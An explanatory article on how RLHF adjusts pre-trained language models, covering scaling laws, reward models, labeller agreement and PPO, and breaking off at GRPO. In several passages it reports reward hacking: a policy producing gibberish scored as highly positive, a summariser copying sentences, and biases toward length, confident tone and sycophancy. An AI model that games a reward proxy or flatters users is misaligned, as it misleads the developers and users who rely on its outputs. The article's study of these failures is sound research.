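# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it shapes a pre-trained language model, and why it does not replace scale

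## Pre-training, post-training and the claim about scale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that it gives answers people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought the method to wide attention in January 2022, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with some version of it.

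RLHF starts from a model that has already been trained for much longer on ordinary text. According to a common view, the model gets nearly all of its abilities from this pre-training. On this view, RLHF makes existing abilities easier to access but cannot replace scale, meaning the parameters, data and compute used in pre-training.

### What a base model is

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. At each position, the model takes in the preceding tokens and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An optimiser then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. This happens over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the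 next token at every step. The resulting model is the base model.

Pre-training loss measures how badly the model predicts. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard formula, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that really occurred:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $w_{<i}$ is everything before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, and a token predicted with certainty adds nothing. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers usually measure the loss on text held out of training, so that memorised passages do not make it misleadingly low.

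A base model approximates the text it trained on, which is roughly how *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes pre-trained models. Given a prompt, it produces text that could plausibly follow. If the prompt is a question, an answer is only one plausible continuation.

In OpenAI's best-known example of the consequence, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, continued with requests to explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the Big Bang and then evolution to a six-year-old, according to the output printed in The Decoder. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after RLHF, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was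 guessing at a pattern, as though the prompt were text on some random web page. The guess is quite good as a prediction, because a line like that on the web could easily belong to a list of similar lines.

A user could probably have got the facts about the moon landing from GPT-3 by starting the prompt with two or three requests, each followed by a good answer, so that an answer became the likely continuation. The example therefore does not show that GPT-3 lacked those facts. People prompted GPT-3 this way before InstructGPT existed, and the main intuition behind the claim about scale comes from this practice.

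### How loss falls with scale

Pre-training loss is unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that it falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Architectural details such as width or depth made little difference within a wide range. In a power law like this, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always divides the loss by a fixed factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, as Weng notes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026).

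The formula in most common use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would suffer, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having trained it on finite data.

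Their published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the curve. They traced the errors to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early, which one of the original authors confirmed. In their corrected fit, the floor $E$ is 1.8172. For the model-size term, $A$ is 482.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.3478; for the data term, $B$ is 2085.43 and $\beta$ is 0.3658.

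The table shows the formula's results with these constants for three model sizes. Each model has 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that minimises loss for a given training budget. Compute is in floating-point operations, estimated with the usual approximation, $6ND$.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 12.6 |
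| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 8.4 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 7.1 |

The model in each row takes a hundred times as much compute to train as the one in the row above, and the part of its loss above the floor of 1.82 is smaller by a factor of about 2.3. Doubling the compute of the 10-billion-parameter model would lower its total loss by less than 2%. A substitute for scale that required little compute would therefore be valuable.

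Small differences in this column can still matter a good deal on tests. Hoffmann and colleagues checked their result by training Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, but Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it reached 67.5%, more than seven points higher. Loss does track ability, but it doesn't translate directly into a test score, because it averages over every token in the text and most tokens have little to do with any given skill.

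The exact constants are not very reliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the fitted law and therefore a study's conclusions. Studies disagree, for example, about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new compute into bigger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow together. The formula also assumes fresh text. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studies training that repeats the same text many times, which requires an additional term for overfitting. The claim about scale depends only on the broad pattern of smooth, predictable improvement that takes more and more compute, and these findings don't change that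 pattern.

### What comes after pre-training

Post-training covers everything done to a base model after pre-training. In a lecture at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) divides it into three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on prompts paired with good example replies. The model is still trained to predict the next token, and in doing so it learns to imitate the replies.

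In preference training, the model learns from comparisons instead of examples, with people marking which of two or more answers they prefer. RLHF, the original form, uses a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), learn from the comparisons without that loop.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies to problems where a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

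RLHF and RLVR can use the same algorithm, and people often call both simply "RL", but their rewards differ. RLHF rewards outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly, while RLVR rewards correct answers, so a result about RLVR does not automatically apply to RLHF. Post-training has also changed since InstructGPT's 2022 recipe, which was SFT, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model. By Lambert's account, developers added RLVR in 2024, and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning has been the centrepiece since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025.

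### OpenAI's statement of the claim

OpenAI made the claim about scale early and clearly in its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). It wrote that one way to think about the training is that it "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. OpenAI added that the procedure has a limited ability to teach anything new because it uses "less than 2% of the compute and data relative to model pretraining".

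The 2% figure is not very strong support for the description, though the description might still be right. Using so little compute makes it unlikely that a model learned a great deal that was new, but it could still have learned something. More importantly, the share of compute that goes to post-training can change. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute, in which pre-training falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These are shares of everything the two companies run, with the later quarters projected, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's ratio for a single model. They also cover all post-training, and RLHF proper is probably a small part of it. Still, the claim can no longer rest only on post-training using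 little compute. If RLHF cannot replace scale, the reason must be how RLHF works or what happens when more compute is used for it.

### Three meanings of "better"

The same announcement reports that OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. This seems to contradict the claim about scale, because it suggests that RLHF did more to improve the answers than a hundredfold increase in size. Whether it does contradict the claim depends on which of at least three meanings of "better" is used.

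It can mean that people prefer the model's answers. The measure is the share of side-by-side comparisons the model wins, and tone, length, format and willingness to answer all affect that share.

It can mean that the model succeeds more often on the first try at tasks that have a right answer. Pass@1 measures this as the success rate when the model gets one attempt at each problem.

Or it can mean that the model solves problems it could not solve before. A single attempt cannot settle this, since a failure may just be bad luck: language models choose their tokens partly at random, and the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random set of $k$ contains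 at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 sampled answers pass, which gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94. The formula gives 0.948 for pass@10. The shortcut $1 - 0.75^{10}$ gives 0.944, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently gives values that are too low. A model that fails three times in four can therefore look nearly perfect to someone who can make ten attempts and recognise a correct answer.

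The gap between pass@1 and pass@k makes the claim about scale testable. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, so that its pass@1 is 0.02 and its pass@100 is 0.87. If training raises the success rate to 60%, a user who asks once will see a much better model, but a user with a hundred tries could usually have had the answer before training. This is elicitation, which makes a behaviour more reliable when the base model could already produce it within a realistic number of attempts. If the base model instead succeeds once in a million attempts, its pass@100 is only 0.0001, and training that raises the rate to 60% is capability creation, because the answer was previously out of reach for practical purposes.

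The claim needs the word "realistic" because a base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text. With unlimited attempts, nearly everything would count as elicitation and the claim would be empty. What counts as realistic depends on who is using the model. A laboratory with an automatic checker can make ten thousand attempts, but that is far too many for a person reading the answers one by one.

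The claim is wrong if "better" means that people prefer the answers, as the 1.3-billion-parameter model shows. It is doubtful if "better" means success on the first try, because elicitation alone can raise pass@1 considerably, and a well-trained small model may outperform a larger base model on some tasks. The claim is strongest if "better" means solving problems the model could not solve before. The prediction is then that RLHF will not enable a small model to solve problems it could not already solve in a realistic number of attempts, whereas more pre-training would extend the range of problems it can solve. The sections below test the claim in all three senses.

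## Turning human comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number measuring how good each answer is. For most chatbot requests, nobody can write a formula for that number, so the first half of RLHF derives it from people's choices between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind InstructGPT, and later versions mostly keep its steps.

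### Collecting the comparisons

The work starts with prompts, most of which OpenAI took from text that customers had typed into its online playground. For the first model, it also had to ask hired labellers to write some, because few customers were sending plain instructions to a base model.

The labellers then wrote good replies to some of the prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. In this SFT step, the model began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by prediction loss on held-out replies, but Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes because human ratings kept improving. Even at this early stage, people preferred a model that was worse at predicting the held-out replies.

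Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking saves labour because the labeller has to understand the prompt only once. But the pairs from one ranking are far from independent, since they all come from one person's judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

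Labellers could instead give each answer a mark out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons because people found them much easier to make consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also had trouble getting consistent scores in early trials with text, and their tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. With marks, one labeller's 7 may be another's 5. Comparisons need no shared scale, but they don't show whether a preference was slight or overwhelming.

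### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Developers copy the SFT model and replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The new layer starts out random, so its outputs are meaningless until the model is trained on human comparisons.

The tie is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

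$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, which approaches 1 as one score's lead over the other grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training then minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people really made. For one comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

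$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores answer $A$ at 1.2 and answer $B$ at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks $A$ is 0.73. The loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeller picks $A$ and $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeller picks $B$.

The correction is larger when the choice is more surprising. If $A$ scores 1 point higher than $B$, a vote for $A$ pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for $B$ pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. If 73 labellers in 100 choose $A$, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore settles at a value that corresponds to the share of people who prefer $A$. Even a perfect reward model has a substantial loss when people disagree. With a 73–27 split, the best possible average loss is 0.58, while a model that gives every answer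 the same score gets 0.69.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 5 therefore doesn't on its own mean that an answer is good. Developers usually set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

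Readers of published scores can easily forget that a reward model is trained only to compare answers to the same prompt. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon post-trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public preference datasets. The rejected answers in one dataset averaged 12.08, while the chosen answers in another averaged −4.23. This doesn't show that those chosen answers are worse than the rejected ones, because the training data never compared answers to different prompts.

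### Robots, Atari games and Reddit posts

The method began outside language, when Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write down a reward for it. They showed people pairs of video clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers while the agent learned from the rewards the model predicted.

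On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but they never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. An agent also learned to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

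The backflip matters for the claim about scale because it shows that learning from comparisons can, in principle, create a new capability. The simulated robot started from random behaviour and learned to do something it could not do before. But the comparisons only defined the goal, and the robot acquired the skill through a great deal of practice, which was easy to run in a simulator. People gave feedback on less than 1% of that practice.

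Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pre-trained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the most cheerful of four story continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. When the model was tuned on 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices was hardly better. GPT-2 could presumably write cheerful sentences already, and a few thousand labels were enough to make it write them more often.

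Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment used 60,000 labels and went less well. The model became what they call a "smart copier", taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, repeated the Reddit task with more attention to the labellers. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, paid them by the hour and checked their choices against the researchers' own. They also collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which made bad work easier to catch. They gathered 64,832 comparisons, and labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones, this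 time without wholesale copying. InstructGPT applied nearly the same procedure to general requests two years later.

The reward model gains from scale too. Stiennon and colleagues also trained seven reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of human comparisons raised accuracy on held-out choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

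### How often people agree

All of this assumes that there is a preference to learn, but measured agreement rates are modest. Guessing would give 25% agreement for a choice among four answers and about 50% for a choice between two.

| Study | Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four cheerful continuations | Researchers with labellers | 38% |
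| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | Researchers with labellers | 46% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Both of these tasks | Researchers with each other | About 60% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two Reddit summaries | Researchers with labellers | 77% |
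| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to users' prompts | Labellers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to users' prompts | Labellers who did not | 77.3% |

In the summary data, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Some of the disagreement seems to come from oversight rather than differing taste, since the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually bought only one label per pair, so that they could get more pairs for the same budget.

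Reward models do about as well as one would expect from this data. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agree at a similar rate, 72.6%, but a model may be able to score higher by always predicting the majority's choice. A model that did this perfectly would score between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs of responses.

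### Errors that more labels do not remove

With enough data, random disagreement among raters averages out, but if most raters make the same error, the reward model learns it as if it were a preference.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human comparisons to train a summarisation model, and it learned to copy sentences from the source. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Checking a summary against a whole post is slow, while a copied sentence is easy to recognise and nearly always accurate. The researchers think some labellers checked for copying as a shortcut. Copying did keep the summaries truthful, and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on human summaries. But it wasn't what the researchers had meant by a good summary, and a simple program that copied the first three sentences did slightly better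 with the same labellers.

The best-measured bias is toward longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was right only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. Longer answers also tend to win in public data. Among the datasets Chang and colleagues examined, the one with the longest answers had an average of 1,055 tokens in chosen answers and 624 in rejected ones. Longer answers probably deserve to win some of the time because they can be more complete, but a choice alone doesn't show whether an answer won for its completeness or just its length.

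A confident tone probably has a similar effect, because a rater who can't check a claim has to go by how it sounds. The summary experiments measured length, not tone, so the size of this effect is less certain. The same weakness contributes to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Even careful raters can disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry fit scores the short answer 0.41 higher, as it would if every rater had the same slight preference for short answers. The reward model gives each answer only one score, so it can't represent the two groups. A language model that maximises this score will give everyone short answers. InstructGPT's preferences came from about 40 contractors following OpenAI's instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues state that the result reflects this group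 and the researchers, not "human values" at large.

Researchers have begun to test how well reward models capture individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models on this ability, then compares the ranking with how well language models perform after training against them. The rank correlation is 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. This is higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for the two other personalised tests in the comparison, but still a weak guide for choosing a reward model.

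### Labels written by AI models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and developers need new ones whenever they change their minds about what they want. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some of them. The developers write a short list of principles. A language model then reads a prompt, two candidate answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developers train the reward model on these picks just as they would on human ones.

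Anthropic used the method to train an assistant "without any human feedback labels for harms", though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Written principles save labour and are easier to inspect than thousands of individual clicks. However, the labelling model's blind spots carry over into the reward, and the model in training may share some of them.

Training a model on a reward fitted only to AI labels is, strictly, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but in practice the name "RLHF" now covers this too. Chang and colleagues use "RLHF" for any reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and their project commissioned no new human labels.

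### Building and testing reward models since 2025

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI labels on a large scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million of them in two stages.

In the first stage, people verified a small "gold" set under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, using similar gold examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, found more pairs like those it got wrong, and had these labelled next. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The second stage involved no people. It kept pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's prediction and sent the rest to language models to be relabelled. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, served as a further check.

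The public labels were poor. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept helping. Some discarded pairs became useful once the team swapped winner and loser, which raised the best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues, who found that filtering out doubtful labels generally made their reward model worse. The results probably differ because Stiennon and colleagues trained all of their labelers themselves, so even a doubtful label carried some information.

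The benchmarks also have problems. RewardBench, the first widely used one, tests whether a reward model scores a good answer above a bad one. By 2025 many models scored above 90% on it, and Liu and colleagues found that gains in that range often did not carry over to other tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%. A separate set of questions, such as "name a colour of the rainbow", have several correct answers, and the model must score all of them above every wrong one. The best model in the paper's results, the 8-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on judging whether an answer obeys a precise instruction,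 such as avoiding the letter "u".

Style still misleads many reward models. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, one 70-billion-parameter reward model was correct on 92.1% of pairs where style favoured the right answer, but on 54.0% where it favoured the wrong one. Liu and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the curated pairs alone scored 97.0% and 86.5%. Better data can evidently remove much, but not all, of this bias.

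A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several answers, but a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question and let each of 113 reward models pick one. The quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, as long as they came from the same starting model as the language model being trained and had learned from similar kinds of prompts. Otherwise, results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers.

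That warning may not hold everywhere. Chang and colleagues trained a model from the GLM family against a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3, and the model still improved on the target tests. But they found the scores noisy, and the reward model could not reliably judge long or complicated instructions. They therefore restricted this stage to 75,815 simple conversational prompts and put it last, to limit how long an unreliable reward could affect training.

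### What people still contribute

Human labels are now a small part of the data but still appear to be important. In the first round of Liu and colleagues' procedure, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over using language models alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that limited ability held back the language models, which date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might narrow the gap with human filtering.

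How labellers worked mattered as much as whether they took part. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good answer to that request should contain raised it by 1.1 points, and those who could also check claims with search engines, code execution and AI assistants raised it by 3.2 points. This is the best evidence here that raters' inability to check answers limits the reward, and that developers can partly lift that limit.

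People add very little information compared with pre-training. The loss uses only which answer won, so each comparison carries at most one bit, or about 8 kilobytes for all 64,832 comparisons in the summary dataset. A reward model can't learn English from that, or learn to detect when a summary has swapped two people's roles, as the larger model of Stiennon and colleagues did 97.2% of the time. Those abilities have to come from its own pre-training. The newer results fit this. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 reward models averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters and 79.3 at 8 billion. Malik and colleagues also found that small reward models built on Qwen 2.5, a family strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than much larger ones built on Llama. The comparisons mainly teach a pre-trained model which of the differences it can already detect should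 make an answer score higher.

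## Training the model against the reward

Once a reward model can score any answer, the language model can train without further human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no demonstrations or rankings. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, since it amounts to a rule for choosing an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They write the probability of that answer as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

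### The objective

Training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of training prompts and $r$ is the reward model's score, so the first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, which is also where the policy starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

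$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the log ratio for that answer is log 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Answers that have become less likely have negative log ratios, but the average over the policy's answers is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

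The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty, in points of reward, for each nat of KL divergence from the starting model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most of its runs, so a divergence of 10 nats lowers the reward by half a point. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a response that scores half a point higher than another would win 62% of comparisons. InstructGPT's final version also had a third term, for predicting pre-training text, which was meant to protect its test scores.

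When $\beta$ is zero, the policy is trained only to maximize the score. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward, which gave more positive text a higher score. In all the samples they printed, the policy continued the story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish.

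The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores were meaningless for strings unlike any review. A reward model has the same weakness, because it learns from answers that resemble the SFT model's. The KL penalty keeps the policy near such answers, where the scores are fairly reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason RLHF typically includes the penalty.

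The KL penalty also preserves variety. A policy that maximised the score alone would give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt every time, a failure that *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls distribution collapse. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to define part of the task in their story experiments. They asked labellers to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

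There is no standard value for $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far away and lowering it when the policy was too close. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model did better with $\beta$ reduced to 0.0325, but runs with smaller reward models did not, as one would expect if a larger reward model stays accurate further from the reference model. Even with the penalty, heavy optimisation can make answers worse while their scores rise.

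### One training step of PPO

Ordinary gradient descent cannot work backwards from the score to the model's parameters, because the answer being scored is a string of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling answers from the model and making those that score well more likely. Early RLHF mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

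At the start of each step, the policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs sampled 512 answers at a time and 2 million over a whole run.

The reward model then reads each finished answer and returns one score. In the usual implementation, the last token receives this score, and every token pays its own share of the KL penalty:

$$\beta \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

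Here $p_t$ is the probability the policy assigns to the token at position $t$, and $q_t$ is the probability the reference model assigns to the same token.

If an answer has 100 tokens and the policy gives each one 1.1 times the probability that the reference model does, the log ratios add up to 9.5 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 0.48, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.52.

On its own, 1.52 says little, since it may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come, given the prompt and the answer so far. The advantage of a token is how much better things went than the critic expected. In the simplest version,

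$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before the token, $V(s_{t+1})$ its prediction afterwards and $r_t$ any reward or charge at that token. If the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.4, the token has an advantage of 0.4, less its KL charge.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the critic. The alternative is to wait for the whole answer's actual reward and subtract $V(s_t)$ from that. Errors in the critic then do not bias training, but the estimate is noisy because it also depends on the randomly sampled tokens that follow. PPO implementations usually blend the two estimates, using a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the second estimate, and lower values rely more on the critic. OpenAI started InstructGPT's critic as a copy of the reward model. It used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, partly because training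 a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made the larger model less suitable as a critic.

Last comes the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. For a token with an advantage of +1, the expression stays at 1.2 once the token has become 20% more likely, even if its probability rises further. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become 30% more likely, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.3. PPO uses −1.3, which still changes with the probability, so the next pass can lower it.

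Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch before sampling new answers. The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but thousands of small clipped steps could still take it far from the reference model. The KL penalty limits this drift over the whole run.

### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

PPO as described needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average takes the place of the critic's prediction:

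$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

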